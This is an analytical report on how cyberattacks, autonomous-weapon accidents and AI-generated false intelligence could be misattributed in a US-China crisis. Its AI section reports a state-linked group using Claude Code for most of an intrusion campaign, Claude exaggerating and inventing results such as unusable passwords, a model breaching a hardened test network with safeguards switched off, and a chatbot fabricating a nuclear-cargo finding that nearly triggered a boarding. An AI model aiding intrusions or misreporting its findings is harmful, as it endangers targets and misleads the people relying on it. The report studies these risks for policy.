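The hackers turned out to be two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and an Israeli teenager who advised them. Investigators needed about three weeks to find them, partly because the trail ran through universities and private companies and some of the records required court orders. Harvard handed over its records on 13 February, but eleven days later the FBI was still asking the university's users for permission to copy the computers in full.

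It was reasonable to suspect Iraq, because the timing, targets and route all seemed to fit. But the timing was a coincidence, and a teenager could use Emirnet as easily as an Iraqi officer could. If American aircraft had started bombing Iraq that month over the inspections, officials might have gone on believing that Iraq had struck first in cyberspace.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

The attackers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted evidence against somebody else, whereas nobody had tried to frame Iraq in 1998.

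On 9 February 2018, shortly before the Olympic opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, a malicious program now known as Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. The organisers restored their systems within hours. Within days, research teams around the world had variously attributed the program to Russia, China and North Korea, according to *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) by Kaspersky, a Russian security company that investigated the attack.

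The best clue seemed to implicate North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in the programs they build, listing the tools and versions used. In Olympic Destroyer, this record was identical to one in software by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and it matched no other file Kaspersky had seen. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, a technical account by Kaspersky's researchers, dates this discovery to 13 February. The researchers thought the match was too good to be true and did not publicly blame anyone.

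The record described a program built with Microsoft tools from the 1990s, but the researchers found parts in the actual program that only a 2010 version of those tools could have produced. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a second copy of the program, apparently built in a hurry less than two hours after the attack. The attackers seem to have forgotten to insert the forged record in that copy.

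By 26 February 2018, American intelligence sources were telling reporters that Russian military spies had carried out the Olympic Destroyer attack and tried to make it look North Korean (ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018)). The American and British governments formally accused the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, on 19 October 2020, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. Britain said that the GRU had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers (CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*), an attempt to frame China as well as North Korea.

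The Kaspersky researchers exposed the forgery within a month, which suggests that attribution was still possible. One of them, Vitaly Kamluk, was more pessimistic, telling reporters that March that it was "not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*). His team had direct access to an affected server and could take their time. If a president had wanted an answer on 13 February, an adviser would have had a perfect match with North Korea and a few researchers' doubts about it.

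### How long each step takes

Rid and Buchanan say that the time attribution takes depends on the investigators' resources and the attacker's skill, and that in a serious crisis political events may move faster than the investigation. They give no standard duration for any step, but the known cases give a rough idea of the time needed. The 2025 case in the table comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

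| Level | What investigators want to know | Time taken in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the intruder got in and what it did | Days: four to find the false match in Olympic Destroyer, ten to map the 2025 campaign |
| Operational | Which people or group did it | Weeks: about three in Solar Sunrise |
| Strategic | Which government ordered it, and why | Weeks to years: 17 days until anonymous officials blamed Russia for Olympic Destroyer, 32 months until governments did so formally |

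The last figure overstates how long analysts needed, because governments often identify an attacker long before they announce it. Even so, a president deciding within a day or two will mostly have technical findings and a guess about the rest. The American analysts in the invented Guam case could therefore correctly trace the intrusion to Hangzhou by morning and still be wrong about the PLA.

### What AI does to the clues

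Investigators have long treated skill as a sign that a government was behind an attack. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes this as a general assumption, though not a universal rule. Excellent hackers are rare, and governments can afford to employ teams of them for months. A large campaign against many targets also suggested a government, because it required paying many people.

A campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November makes the scale of an attack weaker evidence of who carried it out. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, at a peak rate of several operations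 per second. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

The group relied mostly on security-testing software that anyone can download. That removes another clue, since investigators had often recognised groups by the custom software they reused. The hours at which attackers are active may also become less revealing, because an AI agent can work through the night and only the occasional human approval might still follow somebody's working day.

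A government was probably behind this campaign, so the old rule would have given the right answer, though Anthropic did not publish the evidence connecting the group to the Chinese state. The company concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially mount similar attacks. But it also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so in 2025 the attackers still needed people to check the work.

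AI systems have since become much better at hacking. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test in which its staff built a simulated company network, designed it to have no way in, and had the security design reviewed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. The institute put the median cost at $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network.

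The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because no defenders were trying to stop the model and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so a criminal with an ordinary account should find the model much less helpful. Still, breaking into a well-defended network used to require expert hackers, and software can now do it for less than the price of a phone.

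Attacks have changed more in quantity than in skill. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. The size of a campaign is therefore already a poor sign that a government is behind it, while great technical skill probably remains a better one for now.

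Programming style is also becoming a less reliable clue. Investigators look for a programmer's habits, odd phrases and signs of their native language, but a language model can write comments in fluent Korean or Mandarin and copy the layout of any code its user provides. The GRU needed specialists who knew about an obscure record in Microsoft files for its forgery, whereas a forger may soon need only code samples and a request to imitate somebody's style convincingly. Forgers can still overlook something, as the GRU did.

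The nationality of an AI model also doesn't identify its user. Anthropic believed the group in its case was Chinese, but the group used an American model. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, which people anywhere can download and run. If investigators found traces of a Chinese model after an attack on an American port, they would know which software the attacker used, but not who the attacker was. A newspaper headline about a "Chinese AI attack" could therefore lead readers to blame China for an attack by someone else.

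AI has created one new source of evidence. When hackers use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can see their accounts and instructions. This let Anthropic reconstruct the 2025 campaign. But the National Cyber Security Centre says that attackers now use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. No AI company has a record of what attackers do with an open model on their own machines, and if they go through a reseller, the company may see the instructions but not who wrote them.

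### Why an old rule gives the wrong answer

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose governments carry out 30 per cent of serious cyberattacks, and 80 per cent of government attacks show top-level skill, compared with only 5 per cent of other attacks. An analyst sees an attack that shows top-level skill and wants to know how likely it is that a government was responsible.

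Imagine 1,000 attacks. Governments carry out 300 of them, and 240 of those are highly skilled. Others carry out 700, of which 35 are highly skilled. So there are 275 highly skilled attacks in all, and governments are behind 240 of them:

240 ÷ (240 + 35) = 87 per cent

The analyst has good reason to suspect a government. Now suppose that AI tools let half of the other attackers reach the same level. The governments' 240 skilled attacks have not changed, but there are now 350 from everyone else:

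240 ÷ (240 + 350) = 41 per cent

An analyst who learned the job before AI may still report 87 per cent. If she blames a government for every highly skilled attack, she will be wrong 350 times in this example, compared with 35 before. The mistake is harder to notice because the rule worked well for her for years, and because investigators may take months to establish who was responsible.

The increase in attacks would make her error worse. If criminals with AI carry out twice as many attacks and governments carry out the same number as before, non-government attackers account for 700 highly skilled attacks. The chance that a government was behind any given highly skilled attack then falls to about 26 per cent.

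Nobody has measured these percentages. The November reports suggest that most criminals are still far from top-level skill, so the true figure for them may be nearer 5 per cent than 50. The analyst cannot work it out from her past cases, because it changes as the tools improve. The calculation also covers governments in general, so even if 87 per cent were correct, she would still have to decide whether the government was China's, Russia's or North Korea's.

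*Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that wrongly blaming a government can start a cycle of growing hostility. Once an incident is wrongly recorded as a Chinese attack, China looks more aggressive and the next false accusation becomes more likely. The analyst in the example would start her next case with an estimate above 30 per cent that China was responsible.

### Hiding behind the usual suspect

Attackers can take advantage of such suspicions. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of a country that wants to deter several possible attackers but cannot be sure who attacked it. The country can make three kinds of mistake. It may see an attack that never happened, as in 2018, when Democratic Party officials reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. It may miss a real attack, as the Iranians did when they blamed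 Stuxnet's damage on faulty parts and poor engineering. Or it may blame the wrong attacker, as in Solar Sunrise.

In the model, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike at a time. The defending country then sees some evidence and decides whether to retaliate. If false alarms are left aside, it works out the probability that a particular attacker is guilty as follows:

probability that A did it = (how often A attacks × how often A's attacks leave this evidence) ÷ (the same product, added up over all possible attackers)

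The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party and suffers a loss if it punishes an innocent one. It retaliates only if the benefit is larger than that loss multiplied by the chance of being wrong. An attacker strikes when it expects to gain more than it will lose through the added risk of retaliation.

Suppose an attack could have come from either A or B, and the defender finds a clue that appears in 60 per cent of B's attacks and 40 per cent of A's. If A and B attack equally often, the chance that B is guilty is 60 per cent. If A starts attacking twice as often, that chance falls to 43 per cent, although the evidence is the same. A defender that needs to be 55 per cent sure would retaliate against B in the first case but not in the second. Because B is now less likely to face retaliation, it attacks more often too.

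The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on it. AI could have this effect by making criminals more active and more skilled. Every government that hacks would then look a little less guilty after each attack and have less reason to hold back.

The researchers also found that attackers using false flags are more likely to imitate somebody who is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. American officials often call China the most active threat to their networks. China would therefore be an obvious choice for a Russian or Iranian hacker who wanted Washington to blame somebody else.

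In this model, better attribution usually helps the defender. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but making investigators more certain in some cases may weaken it if they become less certain in others. Suppose investigators used to be 80 per cent sure who was responsible in every case, and new methods make them 99 per cent sure in half of the cases but only 61 per cent sure in the rest. A defender that must be 75 per cent sure before retaliating would previously have retaliated every time. Now it retaliates only half the time, and attackers who know this are less deterred.

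In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine a theft of fighter-jet plans that appears to come from China, although other hackers could easily have made it look that way. They recommend retaliating forcefully when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. Holding back would also give officials time to call Beijing before they act.

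The model has important gaps. It assumes that the harm from punishing an innocent country is fixed, though a real country might retaliate. It also assumes that the defender knows how often each attacker strikes and always calculates correctly, unlike the analyst with her outdated figure. Finally, it assumes that every attacker weighs the risk of punishment, which an AI agent that nobody directed might not do.

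### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

The United States has accused China of hacking for about two decades. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a Mars orbiter from American networks, in a series of break-ins later called Titan Rain. China was suspected, but Washington did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says this was because attribution was difficult. By 2014, American prosecutors were confident enough to name individual PLA officers.

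The most serious accusation concerns a group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies disclosed that the group had broken into infrastructure networks on Guam and in other parts of the United States. American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, and that they had been inside some networks for at least five years. The agencies inferred this intent partly from the targets, which included water and energy systems with few secrets worth stealing. The inference was hard to prove because the hackers had not disrupted anything.

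China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center responded with three reports in 2024. The first attributed Volt Typhoon to a criminal ransomware group and accused American agencies of inventing the link to Beijing to get more money from Congress. The third claimed that the United States has a tool called Marble for putting Chinese, Russian and other foreign text into its own malicious software. Marble is a real CIA tool, which WikiLeaks published with other agency files in 2017. Its main purpose was to disguise the agency's code, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to fake Volt Typhoon. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission.

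Beijing makes similar accusations. In April 2025, police in the city of Harbin said they were seeking three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the standard time on which Chinese telephone networks, banks and power grids depend. The ministry said the operation began in March 2022 with attacks on the mobile phones of the centre's staff, and that the attackers later used 42 hacking tools.

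The ministry also said that most of the attacks happened between late night and early morning Beijing time, which is daytime in the United States. American prosecutors had used the same kind of evidence when they described the PLA officers' lunch breaks. The American embassy did not directly answer the accusation about the time centre, but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

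Outsiders can check American accusations more easily than Chinese ones, because Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other companies publish technical details that other researchers can test. But both governments withhold the intelligence that would best support their claims, and each has good reason to believe that the other has penetrated its networks. If Washington sent Beijing server logs after an AI-enabled attack, Chinese officials could argue that Americans had forged them and cite the CIA's Marble tool in support.

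### Better investigators and faster defenders

Pessimism about attribution has often been wrong. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at identifying attackers and have attributed much of the significant activity, although the work remains tedious. Rid and Buchanan reached a similar conclusion a decade before AI agents appeared. A single mistake by an attacker may be enough for investigators to identify them. Publishing the evidence also helps because rival companies check and extend one another's findings.

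Investigators can make up for a weak clue with other clues. In the worked example, the chance that a government was behind a highly skilled attack fell to 41 per cent because criminals with AI also carried out such attacks. Suppose the analyst then finds that the intruder used a kind of server that turns up five times as often in government attacks as in others. If this clue is unrelated to skill, it raises the chance to about 77 per cent. This restores most of her earlier confidence, provided that the attacker did not plant the server.

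AI also helps investigators. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the 2025 campaign, and the ten-day investigation would presumably have taken longer without it. But investigators have to check the results carefully, because a model that makes up passwords during an attack could also make up connections in the evidence.

AI also makes it easier to fix software before anyone attacks it. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the programmers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a month. Horne still thought an unprecedented rise in incidents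 was possible, because many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Fixing software reduces the number of break-ins analysts have to explain, but it does not help them identify the attackers who still get in.

Most successful attributions came from long investigations of spying or sabotage that had already ended. A crisis over Taiwan would give analysts much less time, and AI has so far sped up attacks more than it has sped up the last step of attribution, which is linking a group of hackers to the government behind them. The best evidence for that link is still the kind hackers cannot easily forge, such as an intercepted order or a source inside a ministry. Such evidence works well when a government did give the order. If no government did, there is no order to intercept, and analysts have to decide how long to keep looking before they tell the president that China was probably not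 involved.

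## Accidents with autonomous weapons and uncrewed craft

After a drone incident, unlike after a cyberattack, the hard question is usually whether the harm was intended. Some uncrewed craft navigate autonomously, and a few weapons select their own targets, so they can do harm that no officer ordered.

### How a weapon does something nobody ordered

Sensor errors are the simplest cause. A radar gives a poor reading, and the software takes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

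Software can also fail when the sensors work perfectly. Engineers train it on examples or write rules for situations they expect, and its behaviour is hard to predict outside those situations. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that good training data may not exist for rare events or for an adversary's behaviour on a complicated battlefield.

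An uncrewed craft may follow its program exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A human captain can understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore part of it if the situation changes. A program applies the rule its programmers wrote, perhaps months earlier and for a different kind of encounter.

Jamming cuts the radio link between a craft and its operators. Militaries want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating without the link, but nobody can call back a drone that has lost it, so drones could go on attacking after leaders had agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty. An enemy can also transmit false satellite-navigation signals,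 which may lead a drone across a border while its instruments show it on course.

Finally, two automated systems can react to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same book about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, so as to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by the same amount:

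0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

In 2011, two Amazon sellers used programs that set the price of a book based on each other's price, and the more expensive copy reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in. Uncrewed patrol boats could react to each other in a similar way. Suppose an American drone boat turns towards any vessel that comes too close, and a Chinese one speeds up whenever another vessel turns towards it. Either rule might be a reasonable way to guard a ship, but together they could send the two boats straight at each other in seconds.

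The other government would see the collision but not how the craft was programmed or controlled. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, notes that outsiders can see an uncrewed craft's position, speed, lights and sometimes its weapons, but cannot readily tell whether it is under remote control, what rules for opening fire its programmers gave it, or whether a state or a contractor is operating it.

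Governments have always had to guess whether a foreign captain was acting on orders, but a crew can be questioned, as happened after the Hainan collision. The best evidence about an autonomous craft is its software and records, most of which the owner holds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a highly automated American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. FlightGlobal reports that they also shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its two crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Two of those 11 engagements therefore hit friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

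In the Tornado's case, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire but little training for that decision. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

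Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. That is probably only part of the explanation. CNAS (2017) describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise", and was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it properly, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

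In a third incident, which bears more directly on misattribution, a Patriot radar mistakenly targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar. He treated the targeting as a threat even though he and the Patriot battery were on the same side in the same operation. A Chinese pilot targeted by the same radar would have had much more reason to fire.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and landed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, where it damaged some property but killed nobody. The BrahMos doesn't select its own targets, but this is the closest real case to the accident that worries planners, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

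Pakistani radar crews had tracked the missile, so Pakistan knew where it had come from. Its officers could also tell from the wreckage that the missile had no warhead, but they did not know whether the launch was a mistake, a failed test or a probe of their defences. India knew the launch was unintended, and a hotline already connected the two armies' heads of operations.

Pakistan's military spokesman described the incident publicly on 10 March and asked India to explain it. India admitted the launch only after that (South Asia Times, *Indian Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan*). In a statement on 11 March, it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

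The two sides disagree about whether India had given a private warning before then. Pakistani officials said they had received nothing over the hotline or by any other means, while unnamed Indian sources said that India had told the relevant authorities. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, objects that India's official statements mention no such message and that the sources would not say when India had sent it or to whom. The centre is not neutral, but the objection is fair, because India would have helped its case by publishing the time of a call. Bloomberg also reported that India had not used the hotline, and that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong.

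India then changed its explanation to human error. In August 2022 an Indian inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal (2022)). In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that a convoy had set out with the missiles' combat connectors still plugged into a junction box and that the launch team had ignored warnings, according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*.

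Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation and did not get one, so it had to rely on India's account. Some Pakistani analysts still doubt that account. Kazmi, writing for a research centre in Islamabad, rules out an accident in the strict sense but leaves open whether the launch was careless or deliberate. The Indian government told the court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

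CISAC's *Not much happened after India’s accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* records that both governments projected calm. They showed good sense, but they were also lucky that the single missile had no warhead and hit nothing military, and that the border had been fairly quiet for a year. Pakistani commanders would have had much less reason to wait if an armed missile had landed on an airbase during a crisis.

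India and Pakistan needed a duty to report accidents like the BrahMos launch at once. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* (2022) criticizes the lack of any agreement between the two countries requiring notice of cruise missile launches, but a duty to give advance notice would not have helped, because nobody had planned this launch.

### Uncrewed craft around Taiwan and in the South China Sea

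American and Chinese forces already operate uncrewed craft in the places where a similar accident would be most dangerous. Taiwan's defence ministry has included Chinese drones in its reports of military flights since September 2022. The US Navy first sent Triton reconnaissance drones to Guam in 2020, and in 2023 it sent four experimental uncrewed ships across the Pacific. Underwater drones have operated in the South China Sea for years, and a Chinese crew seized one there in 2016. China paraded much larger underwater drones through Beijing in September 2025.

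Most of the aircraft have remote pilots, and neither military says much about how far its other craft can act alone. But both countries own weapons that select their own targets. Shugart names the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. China bought Harpies in the 1990s.

More autonomous systems are likely. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a wargame about long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before the fighting, dealing with mines and attacking in swarms at chokepoints, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks Washington would probably not use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation. If so, the most likely accident during a blockade would involve a scouting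 drone or a patrol boat, which could still ram a ship or stray into Chinese airspace.

### What the wargames found

Two sets of wargames have tested what uncrewed systems do to a crisis, and at first sight they disagree.

The first appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by RAND, an American research institute. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had AI and uncrewed systems in large numbers. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has published a move-by-move account of the game.

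In the wargame, China's AI system directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died before the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkaku Islands, and the fleets withdrew out of range. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

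RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Two other causes stand out in the Sasakawa account. The Americans could not interpret an action that a machine had recommended, and China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft.

RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines. Escalation was more likely when machines made the decisions and people were in danger, as on the Chinese side, than when people made the decisions and machines were in danger, which roughly describes the American and Japanese forces. But the more cautious arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves. These findings come from one game, which might have ended differently with other players.

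For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a wargame seven times with 28 players who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was identical.

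| | Drone lost | Crewed plane lost |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Teams that planned to send forces to the wreck | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak and chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

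Seven games are too few for much statistical analysis, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they read, only one of the 35 ways to assign the crewed plane to three teams would produce this result. Lin-Greenberg found the same pattern in a survey of 158 American officers. They favoured a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

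Real events also fit the pattern that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than a crewed aircraft. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, Washington responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump explained, "We had nobody in the drone."

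The two studies can be reconciled because Lin-Greenberg's players responded to one loss, whereas the allies in RAND's game had lost a cargo ship and then aircraft before they killed anyone. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response. He also argues that drones make confrontations more frequent, though usually milder, because leaders risk less by sending them (Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*).

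Neither study tested the accident that matters most here, in which an autonomous craft kills people. In Lin-Greenberg's games, the drone was the craft that was lost. If an autonomous Chinese boat killed American sailors, his results suggest the Americans would respond much as his three angrier teams did, because people had died. His players were also all American, so the games show little about how PLA officers would respond to the loss of a drone.

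### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. They offered it as an idea to examine rather than a finished text. The table lists its three parts and two related measures from the same paper.

| Provision | What governments would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
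| Rules of behaviour | Agree how autonomous craft should act when they meet foreign forces | A side that gains by breaking the rules will break them |
| Information | Tell each other about possible deployments in disputed areas | This may reveal military plans |
| Consultation | Have officers discuss questions as they arise, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress | Talks are hardest when trust is lowest |
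| Marking | Use paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous a craft is | Owners may lie, and "levels of autonomy" are vague |
| Closed areas | Keep autonomous craft out of places such as demilitarised zones and airline routes | Staying away may seem to weaken a territorial claim |

The rules are the core of the proposal. Horowitz and Scharre also looked to prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers could stop and seize other ships. Those captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, much like a drone without a radio link. The best rules are ones that each side wants to keep out of self-interest. If every autonomous craft fired only after someone had fired at it, for instance, nobody would have a reason to shoot first. By contrast, submarine commanders in the First World War stopped obeying prize law because it required them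 to surface and expose themselves to attack.

The idea has had some support in both countries. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the proposed agreement was feasible. A participant at one workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on such confidence-building measures that day than in all the time before.

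Shugart's report applied the proposal to the United States and China. Existing rules fit uncrewed craft badly because some require a lookout on duty at all times, which a ship with nobody aboard cannot provide, and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft (Breaking Defense). Shugart recommends that Washington first declare its own rules, then negotiate small changes through the existing maritime talks with China, and only later seek a fuller agreement. That agreement would include shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind a drone's navigation sensors.

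He also wants a way for a craft to show that its owner has lost control of it. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other. A similar signal from a runaway drone would reach the nearest captain directly, without a call between Beijing and Washington.

### Blaming the machine

A government could abuse such a signal by ordering a drone to ram a rival's ship, switching on the red lights and then apologising for the supposed malfunction. The rival could not disprove the story without the drone's software. An honest government would also find it difficult to show that a software accident was genuine, as Horowitz concedes in his 2026 article.

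Governments can judge a craft by what it does, even when its owner blames a malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can observe a drone's behaviour but cannot inspect its code. If drones must stay 500 metres from warships and one comes within 400 metres, its owner has broken the rule, whatever the cause. Governments could strengthen such a rule by agreeing that the owner must pay for any damage and withdraw that type of craft until engineers have fixed it. An aggressor would then gain little by blaming the machine, and nobody would believe a third claim of the same malfunction.

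This should work best against repeated harassment, where each incident is small but the harm adds up. It would do little to stop a government seeking one large result, such as crippling an aircraft carrier on the eve of a war. Shugart doubts that any such agreement would have prevented the March 2023 collision, when a Russian military aircraft harassed and then hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. His own proposal would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, and he expects one or both might do so in a serious crisis.

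Governments may also give a false technical explanation for an incident that was not a planned attack. India first blamed a malfunction for an incident caused by its own officers' carelessness. Pakistan learned this five months later, when it mattered little. If Washington discovered a similar falsehood from Beijing two days after a drone had killed American sailors, many officials would take it as proof that the attack was deliberate.

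## False intelligence and false alarms produced by AI

The clearest public case of a false report written by AI is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026, which Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN on 18 September 2026. There was no incident behind it, whereas after a drone accident both governments at least know that something happened.

### The ship in the Middle East

During the US war with Iran, American forces were using AI more than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. During that war, an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the special forces of all the American services, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. Schuler relates that the chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying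 parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Commanders believed the report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN extract that cites four sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped.

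Later accounts disagree about who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, credits a senior analyst who reread the report at the last moment. CNN's own text mentions only "officials" and does not explain why they checked. A routine check would mean the military's safeguards worked, though very late, but if the discovery depended on one officer's curiosity, the next false report may get through.

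CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Huxiu says the parts were supposedly going to Iran, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not give a destination. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions. Huxiu reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, when asked, said they knew nothing about the case.

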